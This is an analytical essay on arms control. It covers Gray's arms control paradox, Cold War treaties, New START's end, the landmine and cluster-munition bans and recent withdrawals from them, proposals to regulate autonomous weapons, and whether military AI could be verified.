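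Keohane and Martin's evidence on security comes mostly from allies. John Duffield found that NATO's rules kept its members' conventional forces steadier than changes in the balance of power could explain. Lisa Martin's study of the Falklands War describes how European Community members joined Britain's sanctions on Argentina partly because the issue was linked to negotiations over the Community's budget. These governments already wanted to work together. Keohane and Martin concede that institutions would not matter between two states whose interests were completely opposed, and that researchers rarely see an institution change while everything else stays the same. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often military rivals have enough common interest for an institution to help them cooperate.

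### Gray's paradox

In *House of Cards* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray doubts that arms control can do much even where rivals share such an interest. He argues that the more inclined states are to fight each other, the less interest they have in serious limits on their weapons, while friendly states could easily agree on limits but do not need them. Gray calls this the Arms Control Paradox and concludes that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant". Payne (2020), a fellow strategist, quotes this conclusion with approval in his tribute to Gray, *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*.

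The argument depends on Gray's belief, as Payne describes it, that political relations and national traditions of strategic thought determine what weapons states build and what they will give up. On this view, negotiations about weapons cannot turn enemies into friends. Gray also argued in 1976 that the Soviet Union did not build missiles mainly in response to American ones. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said of the Soviet Union in 1979 that "when we build, they build, when we cut, they build". If Gray and Brown were right, the security dilemma explains only a small part of the nuclear arms race, and American restraint would not have brought Soviet restraint.

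The main Cold War agreements do not follow a simple pattern.

| Agreement | Political relations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis | Ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere but not underground |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Détente, although the United States was bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally | Froze missile launchers and kept missile defences very small |
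| SALT II, 1979 | Worsening, with the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan six months later | Never came into force, though both sides observed most of it until 1986 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Hostile when talks began, much better by the signing | Abolished a class of missiles |
| START I, 1991 | The Cold War was almost over | Made large cuts in long-range nuclear forces |

SALT II supports Gray best, because the invasion ended the effort to ratify it, and the test ban supports him least. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, cite the INF Treaty as an agreement that the superpowers negotiated while relations were tense. This is only partly convincing, since the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in 1983 and Gorbachev signed after relations had improved. But Egel and Vaynman also point out that the United States was accusing the Soviet Union of breaking earlier agreements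 while the two governments negotiated the INF Treaty and START I, so some mistrust did not make agreement impossible.

Agreements between states on good terms can also matter. A protocol to START I committed the newly independent states of Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Egel and Vaynman cite European confidence-building rules from the end of the Cold War, which outlasted the good relations that produced them. The two realist arguments conflict here. If intentions can change as quickly as Mearsheimer says, limits on weapons may be worth having while relations are still good.

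The paradox also covers only the extremes of hostility. Let h measure hostility from 0 to 1, and suppose that the value of an agreement is h and the chance of getting one is 1 − h. The expected value is h(1 − h), which is 0.09 when h is 0.1 or 0.9, but 0.25 when h is 0.5. Gray would probably reply that the chance falls much faster as hostility grows. If the chance is (1 − h)³, the expected value peaks at only about 0.11, when h is 0.25. Arms control is then less useful and works mainly between mild rivals, but it still has some value. We need historical evidence to determine how steeply the chance falls.

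The view remains influential in Washington. In the foreword to a new study of American arms control, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a research institute Payne co-founded, calls the book a worthy successor to Gray's work. Bauer, a researcher on conventional arms, takes a milder position. She attributes the paradox to "hard realists", but thinks arms control is arguably still useful, perhaps because its role has widened.

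### Arms control for advantage

Rivals may also sign an agreement because each hopes to come out ahead. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the historian John Maurer connects what people want from arms control with what they believe causes war. Those who blame arms manufacturers and military lobbies want disarmament, which would weaken these groups. Those who blame weapons that reward a first strike want stability, so they would limit these weapons but allow others that deter or defend. Those who blame aggressive states want advantage, so that peaceful states remain stronger.

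A state sometimes agrees to terms that favor its rival because the rival has deceived it, or because a weak leader wants to gain popularity at home. Two states may also gain different things from the same agreement. In 1922 the United States secured more battleships than Japan but promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan stronger in its own region.

Each state may also expect time to favour it. Suppose North and South consider a five-year freeze on a weapon, and each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of being ahead when the freeze ends. Both may gladly sign, although at least one is too optimistic, because their chances cannot add up to more than 100 per cent.

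During the negotiation of the ABM Treaty, officials in different parts of the US government favoured tight limits on missile defences for different reasons. In 1969 the Nixon administration planned a missile defence system called Safeguard, with twelve sites. The Senate split evenly over paying for the first phase, and the vice-president cast the deciding vote. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, concluded that Congress would not soon fund the whole system. They began to favour tight limits, which would hold the Soviet Union to the few sites that Congress would allow the United States. State Department officials wanted the same limits because they thought missile defences were destabilising.

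When Congress seemed willing to pay for more sites, the Pentagon asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. Soviet negotiators insisted on equality, and the treaty allowed two each. But Pentagon officials had kept the right to continue research and some testing, and they and White House officials had secured a clause that let either side withdraw. They saw the treaty as a way to hold the Soviet Union back until American politics and technology were more favourable. The United States used the clause to withdraw thirty years later.

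An agreement can therefore last a long time even if one side wants an advantage over the other. But that side will probably keep working on whatever the treaty doesn't restrict, and may withdraw when the balance shifts in its favour. The other side needs terms that would allow it to survive if the treaty ended at short notice.

### Russian, Chinese and American aims

*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) applies the sceptics' argument to the present. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, argues that the United States wants stability because it wants to preserve the international order it largely built after 1945, while Russia and China want to replace that order and their weapons serve this aim. He would keep talking to both, but expects more dialogue to reveal disagreements rather than resolve them. He also cites the ABM Treaty, which American officials hoped would remove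 the reason for a Soviet build-up of offensive missiles. The largest build-up came after the treaty was signed.

Trachtenberg concludes that Moscow used the treaty to hold back American technology while seeking an advantage elsewhere. Maurer's account of the Pentagon suggests that some American officials were doing much the same.

Russian and Chinese officials make a similar complaint about the United States. Perkovich quotes President Putin saying in a February 2023 interview that the West had "one goal", to break up the former Soviet Union and Russia itself. China's foreign ministry has accused Washington of following a "hegemonic playbook" of instigating revolutions, regional disputes and wars. Trachtenberg quotes Putin on an "irreconcilable struggle" over a new world order. These statements are partly propaganda. A government might make them out of fear or to justify expansion, so one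 cannot tell from them which side is defending itself.

Even if Trachtenberg is right about Russian and Chinese aims, some agreements could succeed. The Soviet Union also wanted to change the international order, and it still signed agreements that limited the cost of the competition.

The number of powers is perhaps a harder problem than their aims. Perkovich explains that the United States wants to deter Russia and China at the same time, and therefore thinks it needs stronger forces than either. Suppose Russia and China each insisted on as many warheads as the United States, while the United States insisted on as many as both together. The United States would then need twice as many warheads as it had, so all three demands could be met only if no country had any. China's arsenal is still far smaller than the American one, so the conflict is not yet so stark, but it will become harder to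 avoid as China builds more weapons.

*Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) gives an explanation for the absence of talks that could apply even if the powers' aims were reconcilable. A government that seems eager to negotiate may encourage its rival to demand political concessions in return. American officials do not want to help Russia in Ukraine in exchange for arms control, and some Russian officials want to hold back arms control as a bargaining chip. China did something similar in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear talks with Washington over American arms sales to Taiwan.

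Weisiger argues that leaders avoid talks partly because nothing since the Cuban Missile Crisis has frightened them as much. A serious nuclear crisis might therefore lead them to resume talks, but he is not confident that it would, since it could also persuade Russia that nuclear threats work. On Trachtenberg's account, however, a crisis would change little unless it changed what Moscow and Beijing wanted.

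### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. A member that suspects a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had renounced its biological weapons in 1969.

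The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon began to expand its secret weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also made medicines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected an accident, but the convention gave it no right to send inspectors.

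Western governments learned how large the programme was after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. American and Russian scientists then mapped where the Sverdlovsk victims had been, and found that most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant. Russia also agreed in 1992 to let British and American experts visit its biological sites, but the arrangement broke down over access to military laboratories.

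This history is strong evidence that a ban without checks will not restrain a government that wants to break it. The Soviet breach began during détente, so it does not support the idea that agreements fail only once political relations collapse. The history also cannot show that inspected institutions fail, because this one had no inspectors.

Inspectors might still have struggled, because vaccine makers use much of the same equipment as weapons makers and a laboratory can destroy a culture quickly. In the 1990s members of the convention began to negotiate an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and commercial secrets. A realist could add that the truth about the Soviet programme emerged through a defection and a change of regime, not through the convention.

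### The end of New START

New START, by contrast, had inspectors. The treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, counting each bomber as one, and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each country could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and check how many warheads it carried, which satellite images cannot show.

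The treaty survived hostility between the United States and Russia. Inspections continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and both countries met the limits by the February 2018 deadline. In 2021 they extended the treaty by five years, the only extension it allowed. American officials had regularly judged that Russia was complying, while Russia complained about how the United States had converted some bombers and submarine launchers.

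The two governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions gave the United States an unfair advantage. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. He accused the West of seeking Russia's strategic defeat and of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases, and said Americans could not expect to inspect such sites. Russia promised to respect the numerical limits. The United States responded to the suspension by ceasing to share its own data.

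Other agreements had already failed. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences (2024) records that the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, after a Russian violation, and in 2020 left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights. Russia left Open Skies the following year.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. Trump at first called this a good idea. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, he said he preferred to have experts work on a new and better one. American officials wanted future limits to include China, which had long refused to join while its arsenal was so much smaller. The expiry left no treaty limiting the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, although Washington and Moscow agreed at about the same time to resume high-level military talks.

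New START supports the sceptics' case much better than the Biological Weapons Convention does. Its inspections had worked, and Russia ended them openly for political reasons. Better cameras or seals would not have prevented that. But Gray's paradox does not explain why inspections continued for six years after Russia annexed Crimea, or why both governments extended the treaty in 2021. Rivalry alone did not end the inspections, which failed to restart only when Russia was fighting a major war against a country that the United States was arming.

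The treaty's expiry in 2026 is weaker evidence, because the treaty could not have run longer without a new agreement. Russia's promise in 2023 also suggests that a state may keep to a limit after rejecting inspections, perhaps because a few more warheads would add little to an already large arsenal. Without inspectors, however, American officials could no longer confirm how many warheads Russia had deployed.

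## The view that rules should come first, without waiting for every power

China, Russia and the United States have never joined the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines, but 162 other countries have. Supporters of humanitarian disarmament, which treats arms control mainly as a way to protect people from the effects of weapons, see this as a model because they think a clear ban agreed by many states can change how even non-members behave. On this view, willing governments need not wait until the great powers trust each other.

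A ban might influence even countries that don't join it. If most of the world finds a weapon shameful, a government that uses it damages its reputation. Manufacturers lose customers and investors as more countries join. Members can also put pressure on an ally that has stayed out, for example by refusing to store its mines. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a study by the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, suggests that negotiating a ban can even lead governments to think a weapon is less useful than they had assumed.

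### Why a landmine ban needs little trust

In the drone example, North would give up its drones only if South did the same. Mines are different because they stay where an army puts them and keep killing local farmers for years after a war. Suppose, using invented units of harm, that mines along the border would do North 3 units of harm a year in casualties and lost farmland, but would prevent 40 units if South invaded. North does better without mines as long as the chance of an invasion is below 7.5 per cent a year. At 2 per cent, for instance, the mines would prevent only 0.8 units a year on average. This is true even if South keeps its own mines, because those cannot cross the border.

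North can therefore show restraint without trusting South to return it, as long as it thinks an invasion unlikely. If it came to put the chance at 10 per cent, mines would save it 4 a year, giving it a reason to leave the treaty.

### The Ottawa and Oslo treaties

A 1980 protocol to the CCW restricted how armies could use mines but did not ban them. In October 1992, six organisations that worked in mined countries or with people injured by mines founded a campaign for a complete ban. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), this campaign gave rise to humanitarian disarmament as a distinct approach.

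Governments revised the protocol in May 1996, but because decisions required consensus, they could agree only on tighter restrictions. That October, Canada invited governments that favoured a ban to Ottawa. At the end of the meeting, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty. Austria drafted a text, and the final negotiations took place in Oslo under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a delay of several years. The other governments refused, and the United States was not among the 122 countries that signed the treaty in December 1997.

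The treaty gives members four years to destroy their stocks and ten years to clear mined land. The campaign, rather than inspectors, checks compliance by comparing members' reports with other public information in a yearly survey, the Landmine Monitor.

The treaty on cluster munitions came about in a similar way. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, many of which fail to explode and later act like mines. After Israel used large numbers of them in Lebanon in 2006, CCW members could not agree to negotiate a ban. Norway started separate talks, and 107 countries adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Governments signed it in Oslo that December.

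CCW members then tried to negotiate a weaker protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions. The United States supported it, but the talks collapsed in 2011 because many members of the new treaty thought a partial ban would make the weapons seem acceptable again. They preferred a strict rule, even if the great powers did not accept it.

CNAS observes that both treaties forbid use of a weapon in all circumstances but put complicated exceptions in its definition. The cluster munitions treaty, for example, does not cover some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition can find and attack a single target.

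### The conduct of members and non-members

Treaty members have given up many weapons. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports that 94 states had destroyed more than 55 million mines, although Greece and Ukraine still had stocks long after their deadlines of 2008 and 2010. Of the cluster munitions treaty's 112 members, 42 have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions and 179 million submunitions, and DanChurchAid, a Danish aid organisation, reports that no member has any declared stocks left.

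Production outside the treaties has also fallen. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. In late 2025 Landmine Monitor still listed 12 non-members as producers, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seemed to be making or developing mines. The other eight had not promised to stop for good.

It is harder to show that the ban caused this. The United States, which campaigners often cite, began its moratorium on exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, and hardly used them after the Gulf War of 1991. Public concern about mines may have produced both the moratorium and the treaty. The treaty probably had more influence on the policies of Presidents Obama and Biden, who gave up using the mines outside the Korean peninsula and said they hoped eventually to join.

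This restraint ended during the war in Ukraine. In November and December 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) notes that in 2025 the Trump administration reversed the earlier limits on American use.

The market for cluster munitions has a similar history. The last American manufacturer, Textron, stopped making them in 2016, citing the political climate, and in 2020 Israel said that its last known producer had also stopped. However, The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports that Israel has since made a three-year contract with the United States. An Israeli manufacturer will supply the American army under the contract, which was signed in September 2025 according to Handicap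 International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026). Stigma made production unattractive while demand was low, but production resumed when a large customer wanted the weapon.

Allies have had limited influence too. In 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine even though Britain, Canada and Spain, all members of the treaty banning them, publicly distanced themselves from the decision.

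The best evidence for the cluster munitions treaty is that no member is known to have used the weapon since 2008, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026). Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of them members, used it between mid-2025 and mid-2026. But states that expected to need cluster munitions mostly stayed out of the treaty, so the difference partly reflects who chose to join. Downs and colleagues raise this selection objection about treaties in general.

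Mines are a harder test, because Ukraine joined that treaty and was later invaded by Russia, which is not a member. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), citing the latest Landmine Monitor, reports that Ukraine has used and produced anti-personnel mines during the war, including some made with 3D printers and dropped from drones. Russia has laid mines in Ukraine on a much larger scale. Worldwide, casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines tripled between 2020 and 2024, to 1,540.

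### Blinding lasers

Governments agreed on the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers by consensus, within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, before any army had used such weapons widely. China, Russia and the United States all joined. Project Ploughshares describes the protocol as a major exception among weapons bans, which have usually come only after a weapon has done great harm.

The ban covers only permanent blinding, so armies may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy for a short time. CNAS thinks this helps explain the ban's success, because commanders can get much the same effect with a permitted weapon. The rule also concerns the laser's purpose rather than its power or wavelength. CNAS expects early bans to last longer if they are written this way, since nobody can foresee the technical details of a new weapon.

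The great powers did give something up when they agreed to ban blinding lasers. A Chinese company was offering one for sale in 1995, and the United States cancelled a programme of its own shortly before the agreement. But neither country expected such a weapon to decide a war. The protocol shows that a consensus forum can produce a ban that includes every major power when they lose little by it. It is weak evidence that the same forum could ban a weapon they value highly.

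### The withdrawals

Until 2025, no country had left either treaty. In December that year, every EU member and every NATO country except the United States still belonged to the landmine treaty, but five states near Russia then left it.

| Country | Treaty | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Landmines | 27 December 2025 |
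| Finland | Landmines | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 February 2026 |

The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the governments cited the "security situation in our region". In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states had jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty because, they argued, the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown considerably and their armies needed more freedom to choose their weapons. Lithuania had made a similar case for leaving the cluster munitions treaty, arguing that Russia was using the weapons in Ukraine and that Lithuania might need them to stop a large attacking force.

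In the earlier calculation, these governments had raised their estimate of the chance of invasion, and they plan to act on it. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. The combined total is more than a quarter of the number of mines that members have destroyed since the treaty began.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only when the war ends. Instead, it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. According to Landmine Monitor, this is unlawful because members promise never to use mines under any circumstances. Ukraine's defenders reply that it's unreasonable to hold a country to that promise while a neighbour that never joined the treaty is mining its territory.

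Supporters of the treaties have objected to the withdrawals mostly on humanitarian grounds. Mark Hiznay, an editor of Landmine Monitor (2025), warned that clearing any new mines and helping the people they injure could take decades. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) urged other members to condemn the withdrawals openly. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the landmine campaign, pointed to Lebanon, which joined in 2026 during a conflict. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in. These replies leave the governments' military argument largely unanswered. A critic could answer it by showing that mines would do little to stop a Russian attack, but this is difficult to show because minefields have slowed both armies in Ukraine.

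Gabelnick had already said in a statement from the Cluster Munition Coalition (2025) that Lithuania's first exit had affected the landmine treaty, and warned of a "wider domino effect". Whether one departure leads to others depends on how many members are close to leaving. For example, suppose eight members value a banned weapon at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7. A member that leaves loses 1 in reputation for each member that remains, and it stays if this loss is at least as large as the weapon's value. All eight stay until a new threat raises the weapon's value from 3 to 8 for one of them. That member leaves because it would lose only 7. The member that values the weapon at 7 would now lose only 6, so it leaves too, and the departures continue until three members remain. If the other seven had all valued the weapon at 2 or less, none would have followed.

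So far the landmine treaty looks more like the second case. By November 2026 no other member had followed the five, probably because few others think a larger neighbour is likely to invade them. It is also unclear whether Lithuania's first exit influenced the later ones, since fear of Russia could explain them all.

### The two-part proposal for autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. In a statement quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), it proposes banning those whose effects are unpredictable and those that directly target people. Since 2021, it has suggested that states restrict the rest by limiting their types of target, where and for how long they may operate, and the situations in which armies may use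 them, and by requiring that a human be able to supervise them and switch them off.

The next table applies the proposal to some invented examples.

| System | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| A drone that searches for human figures and shoots them | Banned, because it targets people |
| A weapon that goes on learning after its launch, so that its operator cannot foresee what it will attack | Banned as unpredictable |
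| A drone that hunts for tanks over a town for six hours | Restricted, probably to a shorter time and an area without civilians |
| A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles | Allowed, with human supervision |
| A program that suggests targets for an officer to approve | Outside the treaty |

Campaigners want much the same. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) calls for a ban on anti-personnel systems and for meaningful human control over the others. It argues that starting negotiations matters more than where they are held, and that willing states should go ahead if others refuse. One option it suggests is to use the CCW itself, where a majority of at least 65 members can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) complains that some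 states have used the consensus rule to block progress. It wants rules in place before armies come to depend on the weapons.

The history that CNAS surveys gives some support to this urgency, since a state finds it easier to give up a weapon that its forces do not yet rely on. But armies already use autonomous weapons in Ukraine, according to Stop Killer Robots, so a ban would no longer come as early as the one on blinding lasers did.

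The proposed ban may also last longer than the proposed limits on use. CNAS finds that complete bans usually outlast rules that allow a weapon in only some circumstances. In the early twentieth century, states tried to limit how submarines attacked merchant ships and how aircraft bombed cities, but abandoned the limits in wartime. A ban on weapons that target people is fairly clear, although a drone that attacks a lorry will also kill the driver. The limits on time, area and circumstances look more like the old submarine rules, and a commander who is losing a battle will be tempted to stretch them.

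Stigma may also be weaker. A doctor can usually recognise a landmine injury, and a photograph can show the markings on an unexploded submunition. But a wrecked car looks the same whether a person or a program chose it as the target. Campaigners would therefore find it harder to shame a government for breaking the rule, quite apart from the difficulty of inspecting software.

Armies may also value autonomy more than they valued mines. In 1996 fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition forces in the Gulf War, published a letter arguing that the United States could do without anti-personnel mines. As many commanders seem unlikely to say the same of autonomous drones, which can keep attacking after an enemy jams the link to their operators.

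### A treaty without the leading military powers

Critics object that a treaty without the leading military powers would bind only the states that pose the least danger. CNAS quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who doubts that anyone could call a ban successful if most of the world ratified it but those that make or use the weapon did not. The clearest example is the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Several of those states have enlarged their arsenals since.

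The objection is too strong in the case of landmines. In the 1990s, much of the harm came from wars in countries such as Angola, Cambodia and Mozambique, all of which joined the treaty. Farmers there benefited from the ban even though Russia kept millions of mines in its stockpile. A treaty can therefore do a lot of good without the great powers if much of the harm occurs in, or comes from, the countries that join.

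Autonomous weapons pose at least two dangers, and the objection is stronger for the second. The first is that armies will kill civilians by mistake or use cheap drones to hunt people down. Many governments could do this, including some that might sign a treaty, and a ban would give members a reason to stop selling such weapons to others. The second is that rival great powers will race to build faster weapons, which will start or widen a war before anyone can intervene. A treaty without those powers would have little effect on this danger. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) names the United States and Russia as opponents of firmer commitments at the November 2026 conference. Neither seems likely to accept the two-part proposal soon.

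The first danger is also more closely tied to great-power rivalry than it was for mines. North could give up mines whatever South did, because they did most of their harm on North's own land. Autonomous drones can cross the border, and North may need drones of its own to defend itself against South's. CNAS argues that in wartime, fear of retaliation in kind restrains armies more than law or foreign disapproval does. A member that gave up these weapons while a hostile neighbour kept them would lose that deterrent, so it would have a stronger reason to leave the treaty than Finland or Poland had.

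Campaigners could answer that their proposal would require states to give up less than the landmine treaty did. North could keep drones that attack South's tanks and missiles, and would give up only those that target people or behave unpredictably. Armies have their own reasons to avoid unpredictable weapons, so even a frightened state might accept that part of the ban. North would find the ban on targeting people harder to accept if South relied mainly on infantry.

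## Which earlier weapons military AI resembles, and what inspectors could check

A state would find it easier to accept a ban on drones that target people if it could check that other states were keeping to it. Optimists about such checks often point to nuclear inspections, while pessimists point to germ warfare or hacking. Each comparison relies on a feature that military AI shares with an earlier weapon, and is a good guide only if that feature helped determine whether the earlier agreement succeeded.

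SALT I worked because satellites could count missile silos, not because the missiles were powerful. It is therefore a useful precedent for military AI only if military AI also has something visible to count, even though both might decide a war. Widespread civilian use of AI need not prevent limits on its military use. Civilians also used ships almost everywhere in 1922, when the great powers limited battleships, and those limits were possible because battleships were easy to distinguish from freighters.

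### Distinguishability and integration

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the record of arms control with two features of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical properties, how manufacturers develop it, where armed forces deploy it, and how quickly an owner could convert a civilian version into a weapon. Integration is how widely the technology has spread through a state's armed forces and economy. Cheap technologies with many uses, such as small drones, tend to spread furthest.

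The two features affect different sides of the trade-off between transparency and security. If a weapon looks like a civilian product, inspectors need more access to detect cheating. If the technology is also widespread, that access reveals more about the state's other weapons and its industry. An inspector looking for armed drones in a factory might learn how many drones of every kind South could build in wartime, and how its best commercial batteries work. By contrast, an inspector at a uranium plant learns little about South's tanks.

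To test this, Vaynman and Volpe listed the weapons and weapon platforms that states have used in the modern era. They checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 and against histories of failed negotiations. This gave them 24 technologies, some of which changed over time, so they studied 29 episodes. They scored distinguishability as high or low in each episode, and judged military and civilian integration separately. They also looked at what states had agreed, and searched the records for signs that governments feared undetected cheating or the exposure of secrets.

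| Combination | Episodes | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, niche | 2 | Long-range rockets from 1970 | SALT I and later treaties limited them |
| Easy to distinguish, integrated | 16 | Warships | Many agreements, with restricted inspections or none |
| Hard to distinguish, niche | 6 | Nuclear technology | Agreements in three episodes, with intrusive inspections of nuclear plants |
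| Hard to distinguish, integrated | 5 | Space technology from 1970 | An agreement in one episode, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". Besides space technology and modern biotechnology, it contains cyber weapons, recent drones and motor vehicles.

### Rockets and satellites

Arms control for rockets became easier as their military and civilian versions became more different. By 1962 American intelligence had located the main Soviet space-launch sites, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the missile force. The American freeze proposal of 1964 therefore needed inspectors at both space-launch and missile sites. By 1971 American analysts could tell the two kinds of rocket apart, because space rockets had grown larger and still used liquid fuel at well-known sites,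 while missiles had moved into silos.

Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for SALT I, whereas Vaynman and Volpe think the change in the rockets had an effect of its own. The two changes happened in the same years, so their effects are hard to separate, but the 1962 estimate is good evidence that seeing the launch sites was not enough.

Weapons in space became harder to distinguish from peaceful craft over time. In 1967 the Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections there, because American officials were confident that they could recognise a Soviet bomb among the few satellites of the time. From the 1970s crewed spaceflight centred on space stations and, later, the Space Shuttle, which could manoeuvre in many ways close to other craft. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Armies and businesses also came to depend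 on satellites for navigation, communication and surveillance.

The superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, but failed to agree each time. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might create "an unacceptable risk" by revealing sensitive information.

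Washington and Moscow still showed some restraint in deploying these weapons, even without a written agreement. States may therefore hold back in the dead zone, although they rarely sign verifiable limits there.

### How far the findings apply to AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone. Any sign of an AI system's purpose would be deep in its source code, and armed forces and companies are likely to use AI for so many things that access to the code could expose other secrets. They suggest that states regulate what AI systems do rather than who may own them. Under such rules, though, other states can respond to a breach only after it has done harm.

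This forecast goes beyond their data. Their list excludes components and technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity. They describe AI as an enabling technology, so by that rule AI as a whole would not be on the list. They excluded such technologies partly because states have little to gain from limiting them, so the absence of a treaty on electricity is not evidence about verification.

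The sample is also small. Among the 11 episodes with technology that was hard to distinguish, states reached agreements in three of the six niche ones and one of the five integrated ones. If the four agreements had been distributed at random, the integrated group would have had at most one about 35 per cent of the time (115 of 330 possible arrangements), so the counts alone are weak evidence that integration matters. The negotiating records are stronger evidence because they show officials worrying about exactly these problems, although the researchers who proposed the theory also chose the scores.

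Governments can also change a technology's place in the table. The Soviet Union made its missiles easier to identify by putting them in silos. A state could similarly make its military AI training easier to identify by doing it in separate, declared data centres, though this would also give its enemies a list of targets.

### Military AI and five earlier weapons

The next table compares military AI with five weapons that writers on the subject often mention. The times for conversion are rough estimates.

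| Weapon | Size of the object | Civilian use | Makers | Speed of conversion | What an inspector sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Large plants, small bomb cores | Electricity, medicine | Nine armed states, about 30 with nuclear power | Weeks to a year | Uranium and plutonium that instruments can measure |
| Chemical | Plants and storage tanks | Fertiliser, plastics, medicines | Many chemical firms | Days to months | Substances that a laboratory can identify |
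| Biological | Microscopic agents, often in small laboratories | Vaccines, research | Thousands of laboratories | Days to weeks | Equipment that vaccine makers also use |
| Cyber | A file | Testing a network's defences | Many states, firms and criminals | Minutes to days | Ordinary computers |
| Warships | Thousands of tonnes | Freight, in differently built ships | A few states with large shipyards | Months to years | Guns, armour and hulls |
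| Military AI | A file, though training the largest models takes a data centre | Almost every industry | A few firms for the largest models, thousands for small ones | Minutes to days | Chips, cables and power use |

The most popular comparison is with nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses it but points out three differences. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led that of the bomb. AI is digital and needs less infrastructure. It also advances so quickly that the technology may have changed before negotiators finish. The infrastructure point is less true of the largest models, whose data centres are at least as conspicuous as an enrichment plant. A more serious difference is that a trained model, unlike plutonium, can be copied. Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of a material,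 and they could do the same for chips, but someone could carry a trained model out of the building on a small disk and have it running in a hundred places the next day.

Chemical weapons, like military AI, are closely related to products used throughout the civilian economy. But an inspector can identify sarin from a sample, and armies used gas for very few tasks, so inspections revealed little about the rest of their forces. Chemical companies worried about trade secrets and pressed for restrictions on the inspections, whereas limits on AI would alarm generals as well as companies.

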